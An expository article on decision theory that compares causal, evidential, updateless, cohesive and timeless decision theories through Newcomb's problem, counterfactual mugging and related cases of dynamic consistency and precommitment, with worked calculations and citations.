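# Updating, dynamic consistency and commitments across possible worlds in updateless decision theories

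## Predictors, policies and the two standard decision theories

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose given what it believes and wants. Under causal decision theory (CDT), one of the two standard theories, the agent takes the action with the best expected causal effects. Under the other, evidential decision theory (EDT), it takes the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken. The two agree about almost every ordinary choice, but they can disagree when somebody has forecast the agent's choice and acted on the forecast. From 2009 on, writers on the web forum LessWrong developed timeless, updateless and ambient decision theory as a family of alternatives with such cases in mind. These theories differ from the standard ones, and partly from one another, on whether an agent should choose by what it believes after seeing the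 evidence.

### Expected utility, priors and policies

All of these theories rank options by expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The problems below all assume an agent who values money in proportion to its amount, so a ticket with a 20% chance of $100 is worth $20 to them.

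Suppose that out of every ten mornings, four are grey and six are clear, and that rain follows two of the grey mornings and one of the clear ones. Someone who has not yet looked out of the window gives rain a probability of 0.3. This is part of their *prior*, the probabilities they hold before making an observation. The *conditional probability* of rain given a grey sky, written P(rain | grey), is the share of grey mornings that turn wet, or 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. *Updating* means replacing the prior with such conditional probabilities after looking, and then using them to choose.

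An *action* is a single thing the agent does, such as taking an umbrella. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, such as "take the umbrella if the sky is grey, leave it if the sky is clear". Suppose a soaking lowers utility by 10 and carrying an umbrella lowers it by 2. Under the prior, the expected daily loss is 2 for always carrying the umbrella, 3 for never carrying it, and 1.8 for carrying it only under a grey sky (0.4 × 2 for the carrying, plus 0.1 × 10 for the occasional soaking). An agent who updates each morning also carries it only under a grey sky, where the expected loss is 2 with the umbrella and 5 without it. Under a clear sky, the expected loss is 2 with the umbrella and about 1.7 without it. Planning ahead and choosing in the moment agree here because the weather does not depend on anybody's policy.

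### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a problem that he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a good record has already examined the agent. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing, and the contents can no longer change.

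| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states conditions that most tellings leave out. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. The agent has plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, since earlier thinking might causally influence the forecast. The predictor is right with the same probability, R, about one-boxers and about two-boxers. Most importantly, nothing the agent knows, including how its deliberation is going so far, should change the probability it gives to the forecast being right, conditional on either choice. Otherwise the agent could not apply R, a statistic about other people, to its own case.

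An EDT agent weighs each action by probabilities conditional on taking it:

- One box: R × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,001,000, which equals $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

One-boxing is ahead when R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000. This simplifies to 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. At R = 0.9, the expected payoffs are $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. The threshold depends on the ratio of the prizes, and would rise to 0.55 if the large prize were only ten times the small one.

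A CDT agent reasons that its action cannot affect what is already in the box, so it uses the same probability q that the box is full for both actions. The expected payoff is q × $1,000,000 for taking one box and q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 for taking two. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever q is, and R does not affect the comparison.

One-boxers argue that, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, they average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000. Two-boxers answer that the predictor gave the two groups different problems. They argue that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes whatever it held, and that a one-boxer facing a full box leaves $1,000 behind. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favored taking two boxes and 31.2% favored taking one. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both if the predictor were right only 60% of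 the time. Neal, who would take both boxes in any version that could be staged today, thinks Nozick misjudged people on this. An experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) gives Neal's view some support, though the stakes were tiny. Between 42% and 45% of participants gave up a guaranteed $1 when they believed that an AI system had predicted their choice, and across two studies the AI framing multiplied the odds of giving it up by 3.39.

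One formula covers both theories. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, a later relative of the timeless and updateless theories, write the expected utility of an action a as

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and x is what the agent has observed. The term P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of o in the hypothetical case where the agent does a after observing x. The theories differ over how to build that hypothetical case. For EDT it is plain conditioning, P(o | a, x). For CDT it is an intervention: set the action to a by hand, let its effects follow, and hold everything else as it was.

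Decision theories also differ in how they treat the observation x. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) calls a theory *updateful* if it selects an action and conditions on x, and *updateless* if it selects a policy and does not condition on x. CDT and EDT in their usual forms are both updateful.

### What a predictor can be

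A predictor, which many sources call Omega, is anything whose behaviour depends on a forecast, simulation or reading of the agent's policy. It need not be superhuman.

The predictor can be a copy of the agent. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and a psychological duplicate sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These are the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's place. A CDT agent defects because its choice cannot affect the twin's, and an EDT agent cooperates. Humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that other agents can duplicate or inspect a program's source code.

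The predictor can also be a good judge of character. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city for $1,000, to be paid on arrival. She cannot enforce the payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy and drives off if she believes the hitchhiker would not pay.

The predictor could also simulate the agent. Neal argues that nearly perfect accuracy is possible only this way, and that if the simulated mind is conscious, an agent deciding which boxes to take cannot tell whether it is real or simulated. The simulated agent's choice causally determines whether the predictor fills the box, so even a CDT agent should take one box. On this view, the case must be described correctly, but CDT does not need to be replaced.

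Cruder prediction methods can be accurate and still fail to produce a Newcomb problem. Neal discusses a game-show oracle who asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides. The condition about self-knowledge therefore fails. The oracle's prediction is based on her being a philosophy student and hardly depends on her own policy. Some of the long disagreement over Newcomb's problem probably arises because people imagine different predictors. Two-boxing will seem natural to someone who imagines a statistician with a questionnaire, but not to someone who imagines a working model of their own mind.

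### How a forecast can depend on a later choice

An act on Friday cannot cause a forecast made on Monday, but the forecast can depend on the policy that produces the act. For example, an engineer who sees at noon that a thermostat is set to 18 degrees can forecast that the heating will come on if the room cools to 15 at midnight. The midnight heating does not cause the noon forecast, but a different setting would have changed both.

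MacDermott and colleagues draw this as a causal diagram with separate nodes for the agent's decision rule and its act. Arrows run from the rule to the act and to the predictor's forecast, but no arrow runs from the act to the forecast. CDT considers an intervention on the act alone, which leaves the forecast unchanged. Intervening on the rule changes both the act and the forecast.

Their diagram also resolves a problem in a variant with two transparent boxes. Suppose an agent's policy is to take one box exactly when the million is missing. A predictor that fills the box if and only if it predicts one-boxing will then be wrong whatever it predicts. The solution is to have it forecast one entry in the policy, namely what the agent would do *on seeing the box full*, which is well defined even if the agent never sees a full box.

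A forecast and an act can be linked without a physical common cause like the thermostat's dial. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines a calculator on Mars and another on Venus, both computing 123 × 456. An observer knows the exact starting state of each machine but has not done the calculation. By the usual rules for causal diagrams, once the observer knows all the causes, neither display should give any information about the other. Yet if the observer learns that the Mars display reads 56,088, they can conclude that the Venus display does too, because both displays depend on the answer to the calculation, which the observer did not know.

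This is *logical dependence*, a link between two facts that holds because both follow from the same computation, with no causal path between them. (Yudkowsky and Soares use a wider term, *subjunctive dependence*, which also covers ordinary causation.) An agent's deliberation is a computation, and a predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator. If the model is imperfect, the link is weaker but remains, just as a calculator that sometimes gives wrong answers is still good evidence about one that works.

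An outcome can correlate with an agent's choice without depending on the agent's policy. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. Smoking is then evidence of the lesion, so an agent following the simplest version of EDT refrains. Yet the lesion contains no model of the agent, and the cancer does not depend on the agent's policy. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference from Newcomb's problem by considering which binding commitments a CDT agent would make. It would gladly commit to one-boxing before the predictor examines it, but would see no point in committing not to smoke.

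Nobody has a full account of logical dependence. Asking what would follow if a given computation returned a different answer means asking about something impossible, like 123 × 456 equalling some other number. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this as the main drawback of their theory relative to CDT. MacDermott and colleagues add that an agent has no known way, even in principle, to discover such dependences by observation and experiment.

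### The three theories and the question between them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had discussed a timeless decision theory on LessWrong without publishing it. Wei Dai doubted it would appear soon and combined ideas from the forum with some new ones in Dai (2009), *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on 13 August 2009. Others later named the result updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients* followed within a week, and the full paper, Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, in 2010. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, a chronology begun by Issa Rice, Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging in March 2009. In this problem, a predictor asks the agent for money after one result of a coin toss, and after the other rewards the agent if it predicts that the agent would have paid. The *Timeline* also records that Dai revised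 the updateless theory in February 2010 so that the agent chooses a whole policy at once. Nesov named ambient decision theory in September 2010, in Nesov (2010), *Controlling Constant Programs*, and credited Yudkowsky, Dai and another forum member, Vladimir Slepnev. LessWrong's *ambient decision theory* entry classes it as a variant of Dai's theory that relies on formal logic.

The two transparent boxes show how the updateless approach differs from the standard theories. An agent that sees the million and updates on it can take either $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and both CDT and EDT recommend the larger sum. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that follows this advice almost always finds the box empty, and it averages $11,000. Under the prior, the policy of leaving the $1,000 behind when the million is in view and taking it otherwise is worth $990,010. A CDT or EDT agent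 would choose to bind itself to that policy in advance but, if left free, would abandon it on seeing the money, so its choices are dynamically inconsistent. The two approaches disagree about whether an agent should choose by its current beliefs or by the policy it would have picked before it looked.

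## Where updating and planning come apart

For the person with the umbrella, planning ahead and choosing in the morning gave the same answer. A short proof shows that the two must agree whenever the agent's policy affects the world only through the act the agent takes at the time. The proof also shows where a predictor can make them differ.

### Why they usually agree

Write π for a policy, π(o) for the act it assigns to the observation o, and E[U | o, a] for the expected utility of act a once the agent has seen o. By the prior, the policy is worth

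V(π) = Σ P(o) × E[U | o, π(o)],

where the sum runs over every observation the agent might make. In the umbrella example it has two terms, one for a grey sky and one for a clear sky.

Each term contains only one thing the agent can vary, the act π(o). A new instruction for grey mornings changes the grey term and leaves the clear one alone. A planner who wants the largest total can therefore take the observations one at a time and pick, for each, the act with the highest E[U | o, a]. The factor P(o) scales every act's score equally, so it does not affect which act wins. But an agent who sees o, updates and then chooses is also looking for the act with the highest E[U | o, a]. The best act after updating is therefore also what a best plan prescribes. (If an observation has a prior probability of zero, its term vanishes and the plan may prescribe anything there.)

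A standard result in economics is that an agent is *dynamically consistent* if it maximises expected utility, updates by conditional probability and keeps the same attitude to risk. This means that the course of action that looks best at a later point also looks best from any earlier one (Siniscalchi 2010, *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*). Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, traces the result to separability. If an agent's values are separable, what happens in one event adds to the total value independently of what would have happened in another, so the agent can ignore everything that might have happened but didn't.

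An agent can always adopt a policy that ignores an observation, so observing it should never make the best policy worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* credits I. J. Good with proving in 1967 that an expected-utility maximiser who updates in the usual way will always seek free evidence that may bear on the decision.

Two assumptions are easy to miss in the formula. The probability P(o) does not mention π, and the expected utility after o mentions only the act at o, not the rest of the policy. Without them, the value of a policy is

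V(π) = Σ P(o | π) × E[U | o, π],

and the planner can no longer work through the observations one at a time. A predictor can make either assumption false.

### When the policy changes what the agent is likely to see

Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes breaks the first assumption. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time about what the agent would do on seeing the million, three policies are worth comparing:

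| Policy | If the million is there | If it is missing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take both | 1% chance of $1,001,000 | 99% chance of $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Always take only the second box | 99% chance of $1,000,000 | 1% chance of $0 | $990,000 |
| Take only the second box if it is full, otherwise take the $1,000 | 99% chance of $1,000,000 | 1% chance of $1,000 | $990,010 |

An updating agent compares payoffs within a column, so it chooses the first policy. That policy does at least as well as the others in each column, but it is by far the worst of the three overall because it changes the probabilities of the columns. The third policy does better than the first once the predictor's accuracy exceeds about 50.03%.

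EDT does no better here than CDT, because once the agent sees the contents, taking one box no longer provides evidence about them. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a version of CDT that chose a whole decision rule, without conditioning on what it saw, would take one box. It would do so because it does not update. It would not need the notion of logical dependence, since the rule is an ordinary physical cause of the forecast.

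Good's result about free evidence also fails here. An EDT agent takes only the second box when it is covered and expects $990,000, but takes both when it is open and expects $11,000. If the predictor will take a blindfold into account, the agent should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for one before the forecast.

EDT can also lose money in a case where CDT does not. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses an example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius about a ten-game baseball series in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the bettor will win it. A CDT agent ignores the announcement because it does not affect who wins the game, and bets on the Yankees for an expected profit of $7 over the series. An EDT agent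 always bets on the Red Sox, because it prefers winning $2 to winning $1 when told "you will win" and losing $1 to losing $2 when told "you will lose". It expects to lose $7. The probability of hearing "you will win" depends on the bettor's policy, and is 90% for always betting on the Yankees and 10% for always betting on the Red Sox.

### When one branch pays for an act in another

Counterfactual mugging breaks the second assumption. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it forecasts that the agent would have paid on heads, and otherwise pays nothing. The agent has no choice to make on tails, so a policy here is just a decision about what to do on heads. With a perfect predictor,

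- paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950
- refusing is worth ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

After seeing heads and updating, the agent gives the tails branch a probability of zero. Paying is now worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so both CDT and EDT refuse.

The policy affects the payoff on tails but not the coin, which comes up heads half the time for payers and refusers alike. Updating on heads removes the tails term from the sum, and that term contains the whole benefit of being a payer.

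The predictor does not have to be perfect. If it is right with probability R about both payers and refusers, a payer expects −$50 + R × $5,000 and a refuser expects (1 − R) × $5,000. Paying is the better policy when

10,000 × R > 5,050, or R > 0.505.

At 99% accuracy, a payer expects $4,900 and a refuser $50. In general, if the payment is c and the prize is b, paying has the higher expected value when accuracy exceeds ½ + c/(2b). This threshold would rise to 0.75 if the prize were only $200. These calculations show which policy is better under the prior, but not whether someone who already knows that the coin landed heads has a reason to pay. They also assume a physical coin, and replacing the coin toss with a mathematical fact raises further difficulties.

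An agent's values can link branches even without a predictor. Wakker discusses an example from the economist Mark Machina in which a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but for fairness she would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat outright, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because he has already had his chance. Her view of giving Abigail the treat depends on what she would have done had the coin landed the other way.

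Few people would call the mother irrational, so branches that did not happen cannot always be irrelevant. But the example gives only limited support to paying in counterfactual mugging, because the mother still cares after the toss whether the whole procedure was fair, while an agent who has seen heads and wants only money for itself has no comparable concern. Wakker also notes the practical problem that, if such branches count, a decision today could depend on everything that might have happened in the past. Machina suggests that an agent may ignore events from long ago once their influence has faded.

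### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Well before the LessWrong discussions, philosophers and economists had studied agents whose later preferences conflict with their plans. They distinguish three ways of handling the conflict, and the Stanford Encyclopedia introduces the first two with the story of Ulysses and the sirens. Ulysses would most like to sail past the island unrestrained, hear the song and continue home, but he knows that if he is free when he hears it, he will want to stay forever. He can instead have the crew tie him to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him home.

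A *naive* chooser assumes they can follow any path through the problem and starts on the best one. A naive Ulysses leaves himself free, intending to sail past the island, but ends up on it. A *sophisticated* chooser first works out what they will want at each later point, then picks "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow", a phrase of the economist Robert Strotz that Siniscalchi quotes. A sophisticated Ulysses expects that he would abandon the plan to sail past, so he asks to be tied up.

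A *resolute* chooser picks the plan that is best at the outset and then carries it out. In Wakker's version of the procedure, the chooser lists all the strategies, works out the probabilities of the outcomes under each, chooses the best, and follows it throughout. Edward McClennen developed this idea, and David Gauthier defended a related one about assurances and threats. *Shall We Be Resolute?* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2009) describes both as arguing that it is rational to replace the usual form of rationality with a constrained one, because agents who do so can gain from cooperation without spending resources to enforce it. Strotz thought nobody could carry out such a plan without a device to hold them to it, but Wakker reports that Machina and McClennen argue that people can.

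Suppose a seller offers a device before the coin toss in counterfactual mugging. It costs $500 and will force the agent to pay on heads. With a perfect predictor, and an agent who would otherwise update and refuse, the three approaches come out as follows:

| Chooser | Before the toss | On heads | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to pay and sees no need for the device | Refuses | $0 |
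| Sophisticated | Foresees refusing and buys the device | Pays | $4,450 |
| Resolute | Plans to pay and sees no need for the device | Pays | $4,950 |

If nobody is selling a device, the sophisticated chooser also gets $0. The difference from the naive chooser is that they expected it.

### Two kinds of consistency

CDT and EDT are theories of what to choose at a given moment, and they leave open how an agent makes plans. The common charge that they are dynamically inconsistent therefore needs a qualification. A naive CDT agent plans to pay the mugger and then refuses, while a sophisticated one plans to refuse from the start and does so. In much of the academic literature, the sophisticated agent counts as dynamically consistent because it always carries out its plan.

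The charge still holds if "its best plan" means the best policy under the prior, counting even policies the agent knows it would not carry out. An agent is then dynamically consistent only if, on reaching each choice, it still prefers what that policy prescribed. Neither the naive nor the sophisticated chooser meets this standard in counterfactual mugging, since on heads both would rather keep the $100. But a defender of CDT can object that the standard comes close to assuming what the critic set out to prove, that an agent should act as its resolute counterpart would.

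*Reflective consistency* is a different requirement. An agent meets it if, given the chance to rewrite its own decision procedure, it would keep the one it has. The sophisticated chooser carries out every plan it makes, but it fails this test before the toss. It expects $0 with its current procedure, and by its own calculation it would expect $4,950 if it rewrote itself, free of charge, to pay on heads. The naive chooser has the same reason to rewrite itself but does not notice, because it wrongly expects to pay anyway.

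Whether a CDT agent would bind itself also depends on when it gets the opportunity. Meacham considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born. A CDT agent would not bind itself to one-boxing here even if it could, because nothing it does can influence the forecast. By the same reasoning, a CDT agent that could rewrite itself would make itself one-box with predictors that examine it after the rewrite and two-box with those that examined it before.

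### Theories that recommend themselves

The philosopher Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision method for a series of problems is itself a decision problem, so one can apply a decision theory to it. A theory is *self-recommending* if it ranks itself among the best options. This property is close to reflective consistency, but it belongs to a theory rather than to a particular agent.

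Meacham argues that nobody should expect a theory to recommend itself to every agent. Someone who knows a coin landed heads, but will have forgotten by the time they can bet on it, would do better with the rule "always bet on heads" than with any sensible theory. Nor should a theory be expected to recommend itself to someone who expects their values to change or doubts they will stick to the theory. Meacham therefore considers only agents who will update correctly, keep the same values and almost certainly follow the theory. Even for them, EDT fails to recommend itself in the transparent Newcomb problem, where it ranks the policy of taking one box far above its own.

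Meacham's example against CDT has no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one after another within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses Eden, which is worth 10 to her. No single piece affects whether she accepts infinitely many, so at each offer she does better by accepting. She therefore eats the whole apple and ends up at −9. Taking only the first hundred pieces would have given her almost 1, so CDT ranks that policy above the one it leads her to follow.

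Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, argues that a theory that fails such a test by forbidding its own use cannot be correct. If it were correct, anything it forbade would be irrational, including using it. But it cannot be irrational for an ideal agent to use the correct theory of rationality. Pettigrew does not treat passing the test as proof that a theory is correct, since a theory that permitted every option would also pass.

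Pettigrew's main positive result is that Leonard Savage's form of expected utility theory recommends itself. The proof resembles the one for plans and updates. By the agent's own probabilities, maximising expected utility does at least as well as any other rule in each problem the agent might face, so it also does at least as well on average across those problems. Several rival theories fail to recommend themselves. One is Lara Buchak's theory for agents who give extra weight to bad or good outcomes, which fails for many of the attitudes to risk that Pettigrew tried. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek likewise find that theories which accommodate attitudes to risk undermine themselves under some kinds of uncertainty about which decisions lie ahead, and that Savage's does not.

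Savage's theory assumes that the agent's options have no bearing on the state of the world, and Pettigrew leaves the causal and evidential versions for future work. The averaging step would fail in problems with a predictor, for the same reason that the proof about plans fails. Agents who follow different theories have different chances of facing a full box, so they do not face the same mix of problems.

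Pettigrew's general argument is also less secure in this setting. Its key premise is that using the correct theory can never be irrational. A two-boxer can reply that using the correct theory can be irrational if somebody pays people to use a different one. Moral philosophers similarly distinguish what makes an act right from the best method for deciding what to do. For example, a utilitarian can consistently hold that people produce more happiness when they do not constantly calculate it. If CDT is meant only as an account of which acts are rational, its advice to become some other kind of agent is awkward but not contradictory. That advice is a bigger problem for an engineer choosing a decision procedure to install in a machine.

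### Cohesive decision theory

Defenders of the standard theories can blame these losses on the agent's circumstances. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that rational agents who cannot bind themselves are exploitable in some situations, and that this is no defect in their rationality. Meacham turns their view into the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. On this principle, EDT's loss with transparent boxes does not count against it, because an EDT agent who could bind itself beforehand would commit to one-boxing and get rich.

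Meacham rejects the principle because a problem with an added option to bind oneself is a different problem, and doing well in it does not excuse doing badly in the original. Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that a theory is not at fault for a bad result that *no* theory could avoid without binding. To show that the weaker principle does not excuse CDT and EDT, Meacham constructs a theory that avoids the bad results without binding.

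Cohesive decision theory, as Meacham calls it, evaluates *comprehensive strategies*. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, where a problem consists of the agent's current beliefs, values and options. The value of a strategy S is

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, iu(w) is the utility of w by the agent's initial values, and ic(w : S) is the initial probability of w on the supposition that the agent follows S. The supposition can be evidential or causal, so the theory comes in two versions. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and does what it prescribes for the present problem. In effect, agents do what they would have bound themselves to do at the start. In counterfactual mugging, the evidential version tells an agent who sees heads to pay.

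This is a policy-first theory much like Dai's, but it does not use computations or logical dependence. It was published in a philosophy journal the year after Dai's post. Unlike the theories of McClennen and Gauthier, it does not require the agent to have made a plan or to have any special willpower, so an agent who had never thought about coin-tossing predictors before meeting one should still pay.

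A natural complaint about cohesive decision theory is that agents should act on what they believe now, not on what they believed at the start. Meacham replies that the theory still uses evidence, because a strategy specifies what to do given the agent's current beliefs. An agent following one still picks up the umbrella when the sky is grey. Meacham also replies that the complaint is circular, because if "reasonable" already means maximising expected utility by current beliefs, cohesive decision theory is wrong by definition. This second reply shows that the complaint is not a refutation, but a defender of CDT could make the same reply to objections against CDT, and Meacham ultimately rests the case on which theory gives more plausible verdicts.

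Some of cohesive decision theory's verdicts are also implausible, as Meacham admits. Suppose an alcoholic likes the company at a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Going and not drinking would be the best strategy if she followed it, so the theory implies that she should go. A sophisticated chooser would rightly stay at home. The theory ranks strategies on the assumption that the agent will follow them, so its recommendations can be bad for an agent who won't.

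It is also unclear what the initial probabilities are. Taking them to be the agent's first beliefs seems arbitrary. Meacham prefers to think of them as the beliefs the agent ought to have with no evidence, and mentions the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in the agent's position as another possibility. The choice can affect which strategy looks best.

### From "I would have bound myself" to "I should do it now"

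People who argue for paying the mugger often start from the uncontroversial point that an agent who could commit to paying before the toss should do so. They then infer that an agent who made no commitment should pay anyway, but this inference requires further assumptions.

Binding oneself to an act is different from choosing it. Schwarz, a philosopher who defends CDT, describes a commitment to one-box as turning one's future self into an automaton, which carries out the plan without making a decision of its own. It was wise to build the automaton, but that does not show what a free agent should do in its place. Meacham distinguishes two easily confused senses of binding. In one, the agent has an extra option now that leads directly to the plan's outcome. In the other, the agent has the willpower to carry out any plan it makes. Extra options help followers of CDT and EDT, but willpower alone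 does not, because someone who uses it to carry out a plan that CDT forbids is no longer following CDT.

The agent must also be able to take the action freely. An alcoholic would gladly bind herself to visit the bar and stay sober, but that willingness gives her no reason to go when she cannot trust herself not to drink.

The best plan can also depend on the theory used to rank the plans. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* examines Newcomb Insurance, a problem from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing the contents, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* adds the option of tossing a coin to decide how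 many boxes to take. The predictor foresees a decision to toss the coin but not the result.

A CDT agent does well in this problem when it makes its decisions one at a time. It knows it will later bet on the forecast being right. If it intends to take one box, it expects to find $100 and win $25 on the bet, for a total of $125. Taking two boxes instead would still get it the $100 but would lose $75 on the bet, so it has no reason to switch.

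Now suppose the agent can bind itself to a complete plan, and it considers taking one box and betting that the forecast was right. If it were sure of following this plan, it would believe that the box was full. But with a full box, taking both boxes and betting that the forecast was *wrong* would pay $175, so CDT rejects the plan. CDT rejects every other plan for similar reasons, except tossing the coin and betting that the forecast was wrong. That plan pays $125 if the box is full and $25 if it is empty, which are equally likely, so its expected payoff is $75. In Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, which picks the best of the stable choices, the agent does better without the power to bind itself and should not use it. According to Schwarz, this is because an agent controls only its present act and should treat its later acts like those of another person.

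The example is not a direct objection to updateless theories. If the forecast varies with the policy under consideration, taking one box and betting on an accurate forecast is worth $125, and no other policy is worth more. The best policy is then also the best sequence of single choices. But the example does show that CDT and an updateless theory can disagree about which plan is "the plan I would have chosen", so that plan is not a neutral standard for comparing them.

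The last assumption is that an earlier point of view still has authority over the present choice. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, offers a less mechanical picture of commitment than Schwarz's automaton. On this view, a past decision does not physically force anyone to act, and a person who carries it out is in rational control at the time. If that is right, a commitment can guide a free agent. However, an agent in counterfactual mugging may never have made a decision about paying, and may only have been in a position where it would have been wise to make one. Bermúdez (2010) finds that resolute choice in general seems compelling from one perspective but would have to guide action from another. In counterfactual mugging, paying on heads is part of a policy worth $4,950 before the toss, but the agent has to hand over the $100 after learning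 how the coin landed.

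## Timeless decision theory: setting the output of a computation, then updating

Yudkowsky designed timeless decision theory (TDT) to get the benefits of a good commitment without anyone having to make one. A TDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the computation it is running. It also updates on its observations, and how it updates determines whether it pays in Parfit's hitchhiker and in counterfactual mugging.

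### The procedure

TDT builds on the causal diagrams of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In these diagrams, CDT intervenes on the agent's act by deleting the arrows that lead into it, setting the act by hand and recalculating everything downstream. Yudkowsky calls this surgery. TDT instead intervenes on a node that ordinary causal diagrams leave out.

For Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky's 2010 paper imagines an agent called Andy, whose mind a predictor can copy exactly. The predictor copies Andy at 7 a.m., runs the copy to see what it chooses, and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. Andy makes the real choice at 8 a.m. If he follows TDT, he proceeds as follows:

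1. He draws the ordinary diagram. His state at 7 a.m. has one arrow to his choice and another to the simulation. The simulation has an arrow to the contents of the box, and the choice and the contents together fix the payoff.
2. He adds a node for the output of his own decision computation, which he does not yet know. The reason is the same as with the calculators on Mars and Venus. Someone who knew his state at 7 a.m. completely could still learn about the simulation by watching the choice.
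3. He draws arrows from this node to every place where the computation runs or where somebody predicts it. Here these are the choice and the simulation.
4. He conditions on what he knows about the starting state of the computation, including his own desires.
5. He sets the new node to each possible output in turn, recalculates what lies downstream and works out the expected utility. He then returns the output that scores highest.

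*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* puts the calculation in one line. The agent picks the action A with the highest value of

Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe),

where the sum runs over the outcomes O. The symbol □→ means "if this were so, that would follow", and the surgery gives it a definite sense. "This computation" is the very calculation that evaluates the formula. A program can refer to itself in this way by a construction that goes back to the logician Kurt Gödel.

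A predictor might find a short cut to Andy's answer instead of running the whole computation, just as the schoolboy Gauss found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. If the short cut provably gives the same answer, the predictor's forecast shares Andy's node. If it is only usually right, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's node to the forecast and attaches a probability, which he concedes is somewhat ad hoc. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, setting the node to one box gives an average of $990,000 and setting it to both boxes gives $11,000, so Andy takes one box.

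Deleting the arrows prevents a mistake that *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2009) illustrates with an example from Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*. Suppose action 7 is worth 7 to an agent and action 6 is worth 6. The agent has evaluated action 7 and turns to action 6. It knows that it always picks the best action, so it infers that if it picks action 6, action 6 must be worth at least 7. The inference is valid, but the conclusion is false because action 6 is worth only 6. With the arrows deleted, the agent draws conclusions only about what an output would lead to, not about why it would have produced that output.

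This also separates TDT from EDT. In the 2010 paper's variant of the smoking lesion, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which protects against the abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of gum-chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. An agent following the simplest version of EDT abstains from gum, as it did from smoking. A TDT agent's diagram has no arrow from its computation to the gene, so setting the output to "chew" doesn't change the probability of the gene, and it lowers the risk of death whether or not the agent is a carrier.

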